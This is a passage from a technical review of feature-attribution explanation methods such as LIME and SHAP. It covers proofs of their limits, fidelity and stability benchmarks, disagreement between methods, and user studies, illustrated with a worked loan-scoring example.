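A cohort also needs a description that people can use. The tree methods provide one automatically, such as "under 2 years of history". CohEx defines a cohort as the cases closer to one centre than to any other, which is precise but hard to put into words. Meng and colleagues suggest restricting future versions to cohorts that follow simple rules. VINE and R-LOCO may group very different people who happen to have similar explanations.

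Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict which cluster a case belongs to. For their simplest model, the tree first split on whether feature 6 was positive, the condition that separates the two formulas. When they clustered the cases by their original features instead of their importance scores, the tree first split on a feature that the model doesn't use. Such a tree is a surrogate for the clusters, so its fidelity needs checking too. If it puts 10% of customers in the wrong cluster, they will look up the description that fits them and read the explanation of a different cohort.

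## What has been proved about the explanations

The errors in Ana's explanations came from one invented model. Proofs can show whether the same errors must occur in other models, but each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the data and the explanation method.

### The values LIME settles on

LIME draws its copies at random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that in LIME's default version for tabular data, the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty and assumes that all features are numerical and that the case lies within the range of the reference data. The only assumption about the model is that its predictions are bounded.

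Their expression for the limit is long, but it simplifies to

*βⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*₋*ⱼ*,

where *βⱼ* is the coefficient of feature *j*. *Mⱼ* is the weighted average prediction for the copies in the same bin as the case on that feature, and *M*₋*ⱼ* is the weighted average for the copies in the other bins. The formula holds because LIME draws each feature independently and a copy's weight is a product of separate factors, one for each feature. The features therefore stay independent in the weighted sample, and least squares can set each coefficient without regard to the others.

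The proof also gives a number of copies that is certain to be enough, but that number is far too large to be useful. For a model that outputs a probability from three features, LIME at its default settings would need more than 10 quadrillion copies to guarantee with 95% confidence that the coefficients are within 0.1 of their limits. In the paper's experiments, the usual 5,000 copies gave results very close to the limits.

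If a bounded model never uses feature *j*, the copies inside and outside the case's bin have the same average prediction, so the coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. Small changes to a model's predictions also have limited effects on the coefficients. If the predictions of two versions of a model never differ by more than one point, each average differs by at most one point, so each coefficient differs by at most two.

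For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's slope multiplied by the gap between the average value in the case's bin and the average of the other bins. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, as it should be, but it is zero whenever the gap is zero. Suppose a lender's score rises by 1 point per $1,000 of income, and LIME uses five income bins that average $20,000, $35,000, $50,000, $65,000 and $80,000. For a customer in the middle bin, the other four bins also average $50,000, so LIME gives income a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect in a test with ten features, where switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

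### How the bandwidth can erase or reverse an effect

The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes a modified LIME that weights copies by their actual distance from the case instead of by the number of bins that differ. In this version, the choice of bandwidth alone can make the explanation omit a feature that a linear model uses. This happens when the weighted copies inside the case's bin have the same average value as those outside it, and the paper gives the exact bandwidth at which it does. One test model took 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second and ignored eight others. At a bandwidth of 1, the theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained.

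In the default version, the bandwidth doesn't affect the limit for a linear model or any other model that adds up separate feature effects, but it matters when features interact. Suppose the lender's formula for established customers also subtracted 1.5 points for every extra $1,000 of income. Ana's income coefficient would then mix an effect of +1 from copies with short histories and −1.5 from established ones. At a bandwidth of 0.85, 60% of the weight falls on short histories, so the two effects cancel. A narrower bandwidth gives the coefficient the same sign as in Ana's own formula, and a wider one, including the default of 1.3, gives it the opposite sign.

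Garreau and von Luxburg also state that every coefficient in the default version goes to zero as the bandwidth narrows. This conflicts with their own result that the coefficients for a linear model don't depend on the bandwidth. The coefficients do go to zero in practice, but because of the ridge penalty.

### Misleading weights on tree models

A decision tree divides the cases into boxes and gives every case in a box the same prediction. LIME's limit for a sum of models is the sum of its limits for the individual models, so one can study each box separately and add up the results, even for a forest of trees. A box with a high prediction raises the coefficient of every feature on which it shares a bin with the case being explained, however far apart the two are on the other features.

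Suppose the lender gave 20 extra points to customers who earn between $33,000 and $47,000 and have at least ten years of history. Ana has the right income but only 18 months of history, so changing her income would not affect the bonus. LIME would still attribute part of the bonus to her income, because a copy of her with ten years of history differs from her in only one bin and keeps most of its weight. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same thing in a tree trained on a function that was flat except for one bump. They think such alignments are less common with many features, and suggest that a distance based on the actual values might reduce the problem.

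### Unused near the case but used elsewhere

Amoukou and Brunel claim that LIME and SHAP attribute importance to irrelevant features even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact. Their claim seems to contradict the proof that LIME assigns no importance to unused features.

Their theorem covers models that divide the cases into box-shaped regions, each with its own linear formula, and assumes that the features are independent. Under these conditions, a feature's SHAP value is the sum of contributions from every region, including those that don't contain the case being explained. For example, the −1.5 that SHAP gave Ana's missed payment comes from the formula for established customers.

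Amoukou and Brunel conclude that a feature can receive credit even if it is both locally and globally irrelevant. But by "globally irrelevant" they mean only that the feature doesn't help to define the regions. Missed payments are irrelevant in this sense because they don't determine which formula the lender uses, yet they matter a great deal for established customers. If no formula used a feature and no boundary depended on it, then by their theorem, its SHAP value would be zero. The two results are therefore compatible. LIME and SHAP ignore features the model never uses, but they may give weight to a feature the model uses only for other kinds of cases.

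The theorem doesn't cover LIME, but LIME's limit leads to the same conclusion, because it too averages over copies from other regions.

Amoukou and Brunel also prove a more favourable result for cohorts. If one of R-LOCO's clusters lies entirely within a region, its attributions depend only on that region's formula. This is right for income and missed payments, but it can't be right for length of history, the feature that separates the regions. Ana's R-LOCO score for length of history is 42 because the other region's formula would have given her 65 points. If the lender changed that formula, her score would change too.

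### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

If income counted against Ana, she will want to know whether earning slightly more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attributions cannot guarantee a correct answer to such questions.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, which is a chosen set of comparison cases. It is linear in the theorem's sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline case to the case being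 explained.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about what happens when feature *j* moves within a distance *δ* of its current value. The prediction might rise with the feature under one hypothesis and fall under the other. The specificity of the user's decision rule, *Spec*, is its lowest probability of being right among all models that fit the first hypothesis. Its sensitivity, *Sens*, is the lowest among those that fit the second. The theorem states that

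*Spec* ≤ 1 − *Sens*.

A coin flip reaches this limit, since its specificity and sensitivity are both one half, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination of the two.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around the case, with part of the baseline outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

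Three models that use only income show why the theorem holds. The customer earns $40,000, and SHAP compares him with customers who earn less than $33,000 or more than $47,000. For LIME, his income bin runs from $33,000 to $47,000, and the copies inside it have an average income of $40,000.

| Model | Effect of an extra $1,000 near $40,000 | Score at $40,000 | Score outside the range | SHAP value | LIME coefficient |
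|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 52 | 60 | −8 | −8 |
| B | −1 | 52 | 60 | −8 | −8 |
| C | +1 | 52 | 44 | +8 | +8 |

A raise would help the customer under model A and hurt him under model B, but the attributions are the same. A small raise has the same effect under models A and C, but their attributions have opposite signs. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise take any behaviour near the case and adjust the predictions far away until the baseline average produces whatever attribution they want. Completeness fixes the total attribution, and linearity assigns all of it to the one feature the model uses.

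The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two customers who share every bin get the same coefficients even if the model scores them differently, so the coefficients can't add up to both predictions. But the last column of the table shows that the default version of LIME has the same weakness as the methods the theorem does cover. Its coefficient depends on *M*₋*ⱼ*, which comes entirely from copies outside the customer's bin. LIME can do better without the bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg cite a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that its explanations are then close to those of methods based on the model's slope at the case.

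### Guarantees and typical cases

The theorem is about guarantees, so a single pair of models is enough of a counterexample to rule one out. The theorem doesn't show how often a lender or hospital would train such models. It would still apply to a rule that gave the right answer for 99% of the models people use.

Bilodeau and colleagues try to address this with a result about averages. They consider models of the form *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, where *n* is at least 2 and *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, they state, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Their only condition is that *xⁿ* averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline, which isn't enough to guarantee that range. If *n* is 2 and the baseline is a single case at 0.8, the condition holds but the signs disagree only about 2% of the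 time. The stated range is correct if *x* also averages zero over the baseline. Even then, the result covers only a hand-picked family of simple curves, and trained models could behave better or worse.

Their experiments are more informative about typical cases. On neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. A version of LIME that draws its copies near the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

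### Ways around the theorem

One option is to ask only whether a small change to the case will raise or lower the prediction. For a smooth model, the slope at the case shows this without a baseline, provided the change is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the slope alone. For example, the slope of Ana's score with respect to her length of history is zero, yet another six months would add 13 points.

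Another is to restrict the class of models. If the user knows that a model is linear and its features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its slope multiplied by its difference from the average. A customer who earns $8,000 less than average and gets −8 for income can work out that each extra $1,000 adds one point. Assuming only that predictions can't change too abruptly doesn't help, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof also covers such models.

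The most practical way out is to query the model directly. To find out whether Ana's missed payment matters, the lender can submit her file without it and see that the score is still 52. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for models whose prediction changes by at most *L* per unit of a feature. Suppose the user wants to detect any response of at least *ε* within a range *δ*, and submits *n* random values from that range. They put the probability of detecting it at

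1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))*ⁿ*,

and the test never reports a response that isn't there. With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five queries detect a response to one feature 92% of the time. But if the user has to vary ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 queries. Someone who can query the model may therefore not need an attribution for a simple question, while a question about many features at once quickly becomes expensive.

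### Recourse and robustness

In *Attribution-based explanations that provide recourse cannot be robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that no attribution method can be robust and provide recourse for every model. An attribution is robust here if it changes continuously with the input, so that two nearly identical people get nearly identical numbers. It provides recourse if it points each person towards a change that would get them the decision they want.

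Suppose a lender offers a subsidised loan to people who earn at most $30,000 and an ordinary loan to those who earn at least $50,000, and refuses everyone in between. Applicants can change their income by up to $10,000. The attribution for income must be positive for someone earning $41,000, who can qualify only by earning more, and negative for someone earning $39,000, who can qualify only by earning less. If the attribution changes continuously with income, it must be zero at $40,000. But an applicant earning $40,000 could qualify by earning either more or less, and an attribution of zero doesn't indicate either option.

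Bilodeau and colleagues explain that this result covers continuous methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but that the failure occurs only near points where the best direction switches. Their own theorem applies at any case, provided that the attribution is complete and linear. Default LIME avoids the new contradiction only because it is not robust, since its coefficients can jump when a case crosses from one bin to the next. A list of counterfactuals can present several options without combining them into one number, so the applicant with $40,000 could receive both options.

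### Checking explanations from the outside

An auditor, such as a regulator or a group of customers, may be unable to query a model with its own cases. For this situation, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves bounds on how many predictions and explanations the auditor must collect to check whether local explanations are consistent with the model's decisions. The number grows as the explanations cover smaller regions.

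To test the explanation Ana received, an auditor needs to see the model's decisions for other customers in the region that explanation covers. If the region contains a share *q* of all customers, the auditor must draw 5/*q* customers at random, on average, to find five in it.

- A cohort explanation for everyone with a short history covers half of the customers, so the auditor needs 10.
- Ana's anchor covers one customer in eight, so the auditor needs 40.
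- If a region covers a tenth of the customers on each of three independent features, the auditor needs 5,000. With ten features, the number rises to 50 billion.

The most local explanations are the hardest to check by comparing cases. With a high-dimensional model, a company could give every customer an invented explanation, and the customers might never find two cases close enough to expose a contradiction. Cohort explanations cover larger regions, so they are much easier to check if the company states exactly who belongs to each cohort.

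### Rankings of correlated features

The results above concern a model that is already trained. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study what happens to a global ranking of features when a developer retrains the model. They call a ranking faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it ranks every pair of features (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense). The preprint's theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties when features are correlated.

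The proof rests on the "Rashomon property", the assumption that equally good models exist which rank two correlated features in opposite orders. If *φⱼ*(*f*) is the importance of feature *j* in model *f*, then for some pair of features and two such models,

*φⱼ*(*f*) > *φₖ*(*f*)  and  *φₖ*(*f′*) > *φⱼ*(*f′*).

A faithful ranking must put *j* first for model *f* and *k* first for model *f′*. A stable ranking must give the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't resolve this conflict by placing *j* and *k* in a tie.

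The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the theorem matters only where the assumption holds. It clearly holds if two features carry identical information. If every customer's monthly spending were a fixed share of income, one model could use only income and another only spending, and they would make the same predictions. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for features that are only correlated. If income predicts repayment better than spending does, and the lender has enough data, retrained models may almost always rank income first.

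Caraker and colleagues derive the property from symmetry. They assume that the correlated features are interchangeable in the data and that the training procedure can favour any of them. Two such features are then equally likely to be ranked in either order. Caraker and colleagues also estimate that in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small trees in sequence, a single model gives the favoured feature 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times the importance of the other, where *ρ* is their correlation. At *ρ* = 0.8 the ratio is 2.8, although both features are equally informative. This formula needed a correction to match their experiments. Random forests have no such lasting imbalance.

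A computer program has checked the proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The estimates assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it, which is only approximately true of real models. The preprint also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. The preprint's survey found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, which suggests that the problem is common, but this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

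Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging their importance scores, and reporting a tie between two features when the remaining difference could be noise. They put the minimum number of models at 2.71*σ*²/*Δ*², where *Δ* is the true difference in average importance and *σ* is how much that difference varies between models. If *σ* is three times *Δ*, this comes to 25 models. If the features are interchangeable, *Δ* is zero and no number of models will separate them, so a tie is the correct answer.

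An average over 25 models helps a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it would be the wrong explanation for Ana, because only one of those models refused her. A feature ranking for that model can be faithful and complete even if the ranking for the lender's next model is different.

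## What computer tests show about fidelity, stability and agreement

Proofs establish what an explanation method can guarantee, but not how often it goes wrong on the models people train. Researchers measure that with tests that need no human subjects. In one, they train a readable model, so that they know which features it uses, and check whether the explanation lists those features. In another, they explain the same case many times and compare the results. They can also score a surrogate by how well it predicts the black box's outputs on altered cases. The usual scores are R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is 0 for a perfect match.

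### The simulations of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on the same classifiers for which the Parzen-window method missed many of the right words. The classifiers were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees for book and DVD reviews, with 2,000 reviews of each kind. LIME, which could list ten words per review, found over 90% of the words the models used (its recall).

Recall doesn't penalise irrelevant words, so if a tree used only four words in a review, LIME could list those four and six others and still score 100%. The test also suited LIME because the models worked from individual words, which is how LIME describes a text. It was still not trivial, since a simpler method that repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes did much worse on the decision trees, where removing one word often had no effect.

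The next test simulated a user who distrusts certain features. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user had to judge each prediction from its explanation alone. LIME led to better judgements than three other methods on both datasets, for every type of black-box model they tested.

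In the last simulation, a simulated user chose between two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten fake features, each of which appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but equally often in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5, so validation accuracy could not identify the better one. The user read a few explanations, marked any fake features in them as untrustworthy, and picked the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME led the user to the better classifier more often than the word-removal method did. Choosing the explanations with SP-LIME instead of at random helped most when the user saw only a few.

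This simulated user recognised every fake feature that appeared in an explanation. The result therefore shows that the explanations contained the information needed for the choice, but not whether a person would notice it.

### Rerunning LIME on the same case

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) used artificial data that resemble the loan model to test how much LIME's random copies change its explanations. A decision tree divides the cases into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determine the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

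The features LIME selected varied between runs. In some regions, it also mostly selected features that separate the regions from one another instead of those that matter inside them. When Zhang and colleagues drew the copies for one of these cases from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, LIME found the three features that mattered there.

More copies would reduce the first problem but not the second, because LIME's coefficients converge to averages that include other regions. A stable result can therefore be misleading. With an unlimited bandwidth and 5,000 copies, Ana's coefficient for a missed payment would stay close to −7.5, typically varying by only about 0.2 points between runs, although the true effect is 0.

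In their last example, Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on a random forest that imitates COMPAS, a commercial system for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. They called LIME's explanations trustworthy because 50 runs kept selecting the same five features, including race and age, for both of the defendants they examined. That judgment was too generous, because this consistency rules out sampling noise but doesn't show that the features are the right ones.

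"Stability" can also mean several things. Knab and colleagues use it to cover changes in an explanation that come from rerunning the method, slightly altering the case, or the model itself. They point out that a user who sees an explanation change can't tell which of these caused it.

### Repairs tested in 2025 and 2026

Most attempts to repair LIME change the copies it learns from or replace its linear formula with a more flexible surrogate.

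*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) draws 150 points close to the case and searches for the smallest change to each that flips the model's prediction. From there it searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction back. For each point, this gives a pair on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs. The output is still a short list of weights, but they describe the nearest part of the boundary, which may be some distance from the case.

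Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six public datasets, including credit defaults and breast cancer, with three neural networks for each. The best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. To measure stability, they added slight noise to each case and compared the five most important features before and after, dividing the number of features that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. ABLE scored between 0.901 and 0.932, depending on the version, and LIME scored 0.878.

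The fidelity comparison favours ABLE because each method was scored on its own neighbourhood. ABLE's points lay within 0.2 standard deviations of the case, while LIME's came from a much wider area, where it is harder for any simple formula to match the model. The stability scores also need care because one dataset has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four and score at least 0.67.

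Three of ABLE's four versions need the model's internal slopes, so they are not model-agnostic. The fourth needs only predictions, but its average R² was 0.831 and it took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The slope-based versions would also miss the two-year cutoff in the lender's model, as would Wachter and colleagues' search for counterfactuals.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace LIME's usual surrogate with a neural decision tree. The tree starts as an ordinary one, which sends each case down one branch at every split. The program then softens the splits, so that a case near a split goes partly down both branches, and adjusts all the splits together to match the black box. They compared it with linear and ordinary tree surrogates on eight datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as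 the black box. They measured stability as the average similarity of the explanations from repeated runs, with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
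| *Average of all eight* | *0.507* | *0.602* | *0.746* | *0.994* | *0.955* |

The neural tree matched the black box better than the linear formula on seven of the eight datasets, all except Ames Housing. Its explanations varied more between runs on all eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That might help an analyst who runs the method many times and compares the scores, but it does not help a customer who receives only one explanation.

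They describe the extra computation as modest. They also argue that users can still read the tree by following a path from top to bottom, but this is doubtful at their settings because the splits start out very soft. An ordinary tree gives a case −1 or +1 at each split, depending on the branch. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a case 0.1 above a split initially gets only 0.1, so a single path would leave out much of the calculation.

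*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduced HF-LIME, which draws altered copies of a case from a ball around it and fits a piecewise linear formula, whose slope can change at chosen points. Across five datasets, three kinds of model and six bandwidths, its RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of ball but keeps the linear formula, reduced the error by 47%, so most of the improvement doesn't require a more complicated explanation.

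Some of LIME's errors in this test are suspiciously large. The models output probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5, yet LIME's RMSE reached 0.985 for a neural network on the breast cancer data. Almost any modification of LIME would look good compared with an error that large. Shrestha and colleagues also describe HF-LIME as more stable, but they measured how much the error varied between cases, not whether reruns give the same explanation.

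The bent formula can be hard to summarise. Suppose a score rises by 1 point per $1,000 of income until it reaches 60 at $50,000, and then stays there. HF-LIME could write this exactly as

60 − max(0, 50 − income in thousands).

Shrestha and colleagues use each piece's coefficient as its contribution, which here is −1. A user who saw only this number would think that income lowers the score. The full formula has high fidelity, but the program can lose some of that fidelity when it reduces the formula to one number per feature.

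The papers on ABLE and neural trees both report an average R² of about 0.5 for LIME's linear surrogate, although their datasets and neighbourhoods differ. Standard LIME is therefore likely to miss a good part of a neural network's behaviour, and analysts should check the R² before showing anyone the weights. Sampling the perturbed copies closer to the case being explained seems the best first fix, since it doesn't make the explanation longer.

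### When explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten features. Of them, 84% saw a disagreement if two explanations listed different top features, 76% if the explanations gave those features opposite signs, and 72% if they put them in a different order. The relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score, also mattered to 64%. All but one thought the numbers themselves can't be compared, because LIME reports the coefficients of a formula and SHAP reports shares of a prediction.

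Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

|top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| / *k*.

*Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, *sign agreement* only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only those that match in both position and sign. The other two measures apply to a set of features that the user chooses. *Rank correlation* measures how similarly the explanations order the whole set, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that they put in the same order.

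Researchers measured how far six explanation methods agreed on eight models and four datasets. The methods often disagreed, across different types of model and data. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

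Some of these disagreements may be less serious than they look, because LIME's coefficients depend on the features' units. With unlimited bandwidth, LIME gives Ana 0.5 points per $1,000 of income, −7.5 per missed payment and +13 for an established history. SHAP gives her −6 for income, −1.5 for the missed payment and −6 for her history. LIME's two largest numbers in absolute value are for history and missed payments, while SHAP's are for history and income, so feature agreement for the top two is 0.5. If the lender multiplies each LIME coefficient by that feature's standard deviation among its customers, the coefficients become 10 for income, −6 for missed payments and 6.5 for history, and feature agreement rises to 1.

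Sign agreement for the same two features is 0, although the explanations don't contradict each other. LIME gives income a plus sign because a higher income raises the score, while SHAP gives it a minus sign because Ana's income is below average. An analyst should check that two methods measure the same thing before treating a difference as an error in one of them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that a developer can control how much the methods differ. This produces a different model and doesn't show which method was right about the original model. Agreement can also be misleading, as when LIME and SHAP both count Ana's missed payment against her.

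### Equally accurate models, different genes

Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied models that use the activity of 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Researchers often treat the genes most important to such a model as a biological finding and publish them as a "panel".

Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, one for each combination of 100 penalty strengths and 100 divisions of the patients into training and test groups. Their average accuracy was 98.4%. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but their highest-ranked genes were different. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never for weakly penalised ones. Another gene, CCK,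 was among the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and for weakly penalised ones in 87.

These differences come from the models. Within each division, every model learned from the same patients, and only the penalty varied. A logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution for a given penalty, so training adds no randomness. SHAP also gives exactly the same explanation for it each time. The important genes changed with the penalty under both SHAP and LIME.

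The penalty has this effect because a very strong one makes each gene's weight roughly proportional to how well that gene alone tracks the diagnosis, whereas a weak one lets the model use combinations of genes. Both models can classify patients well, and each explanation can be correct for its own model. An explainer that gave the same panel for both would be wrong about at least one of them.

The choice of explainer affects how the differences appear. LIME's explanations fell into two groups in every division of the patients, while SHAP's fell into anywhere from two to six. Bensmail therefore makes no claim about the true number of groups. Each explanation is also a cohort explanation, because it averages the attributions of 200 patients who were hard for a separate model to classify. A panel for patients with clearer diagnoses might look different.

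Researchers often train models with a range of penalties and average the explanations to try to get a more reliable panel. Bensmail simulated this and found that the average panel shared 41 of its 50 genes with the most similar single model. The centre of the penalty range largely determined which model was most similar. In 43 of 50 simulations, the panel combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any of the trained models did. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 panels.

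Results were worse in a reconstruction of a published biomarker study, in which Bensmail retrained the model on 20 resamples of the patients. Even the model closest to the average panel contained only 23 of the panel's 50 genes, and no gene in the panel appeared in all 20 models.

This complicates the advice of Caraker and colleagues to average importance scores over many models. An average describes only the models that went into it, so a scientist who reports one should also report how she chose them. The strongly penalised models at one end of Bensmail's range were slightly more accurate than those at the other end in 96 of the 100 divisions. The default setting of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, always produced a model from the other end.

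### Testing counterfactuals and highlighted features

An analyst can easily test a counterfactual on the current model by submitting the changed case and reading the prediction. To test whether it would still work after retraining, the analyst can train many models on resampled data and count how many give the changed case the wanted decision.

The smallest possible change does badly in such a test because it places the person exactly on the decision boundary. Suppose that retraining shifts all new customers' scores by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If Ana raises her income by $8,000, her score reaches exactly 60, and half of the retrained models reject her. An increase of $10,000 lowers that share to 16%, and an increase of $12,000 lowers it to 2%, though she might not have needed the extra $4,000.

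A margin in one feature doesn't protect against every change. If retraining moved the two-year threshold to 30 months, Ana would still be a new customer after waiting six months and would still score 52. Bensmail's results suggest that larger shifts are also possible, since changing the penalty alone can alter which features matter most. A lender that wants its advice to stay valid could promise to honour it for a period, whatever the new model predicts.

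Another test checks whether changing a feature that an explanation highlights can change the decision. The analyst lists the values the person could realistically reach, changes one feature at a time, and counts how many of the changes lead to approval. For changes Ana could make over the next year, the result might be as follows.

| Feature | Changes tried | Changes that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|
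| Income | Raises of $1,000 to $10,000, in steps of $1,000 | 3 of 10 |
| Length of history | 1 to 12 more months | 7 of 12 |
| Missed payments | Clearing the one missed payment | 0 of 1 |

An explanation that emphasised the missed payment would mislead Ana. The test also detects the effect of her history, which the slope at her case does not show. But the counts depend on which changes the analyst considers realistic. For example, if Ana could raise her income by at most $5,000, income would score zero.

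Changing one feature at a time can also miss changes that only work together. Ben has 2 missed payments, and the lender would still refuse him if he only waited six months or only cleared one missed payment. If he did both, he would score 65 and get the loan.

The same approach works for a language model that writes a counterfactual for its own answer. An analyst can submit the edited text in a new session to see whether the answer changes, then undo parts of the edit to see whether a smaller one would have been enough. Both checks are necessary because a very small edit might not change the answer, and rewriting the whole text could change it but would reveal little about what the answer depended on.

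### When the test cases are unrealistic

Most fidelity scores measure how well a surrogate matches the model on artificial copies, many of which may describe people who could not exist. Krishna and colleagues note that earlier researchers had exploited weaknesses in LIME and SHAP to make unfair models look fair. Suppose a lender's model uses race when an application looks real and income when it doesn't. If nearly all of LIME's copies look unreal, the surrogate will attribute the decision to income and match the model on nearly every copy, so its R² could be close to 1 even though the explanation is false for every real applicant.

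Tests that delete features have a similar problem. Setting a customer's income to zero, for example, may create a case unlike any in the training data, and the model's response may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary customers. A method called Remove and Retrain avoids this by training a new model without the features that an explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is good, the new model should be much less accurate. But this tests a different model from the one that made the decision. If the original model uses only income, the new one may be just as accurate with another feature that carries the same information, and the test would then reject a correct explanation.

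Analysts can avoid artificial copies by scoring explanations on real cases that they did not use to fit the surrogate. Like an outside audit, this is much easier for a cohort than for one person, because few customers closely resemble Ana.

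## What experiments with people show

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. To find out whether explanations help, researchers show them to people and record how people rate them, what people can predict with them, or what people decide. The results depend heavily on which of these the researchers record.

### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and decision quality

Suppose the lender gives Ana the LIME explanation with an unlimited bandwidth (0.5 points per $1,000 of income, −7.5 per missed payment). She is satisfied with the explanation because it is clear, and she trusts the model because it now seems reasonable to her. She calculates that clearing her missed payment and earning $1,000 more would bring her score to 60, but the model would give her 53. The explanation hasn't helped her understand the model, and if she spends her savings on the missed payment instead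 of waiting six months, it has led her to a worse decision.

| Outcome | What researchers usually measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, complete or useful an explanation is |
| Trust | Ratings of the model, or how often people let it decide for them |
| Understanding | How often people correctly predict what the model will do |
| Decision quality | How good people's own choices or estimates are |

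More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. An explanation of a bad model ought to reduce trust.

### LIME's first users

The first experiments with LIME used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words from the data by hand. To test both versions outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

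| | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the test set. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to read explanations of both and say which would do better in the real world. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each of them saw explanations of both classifiers side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or the simpler word-removal method, and the researchers picked the documents either at random or with the SP-LIME procedure. They tested each of the four combinations on 100 people.

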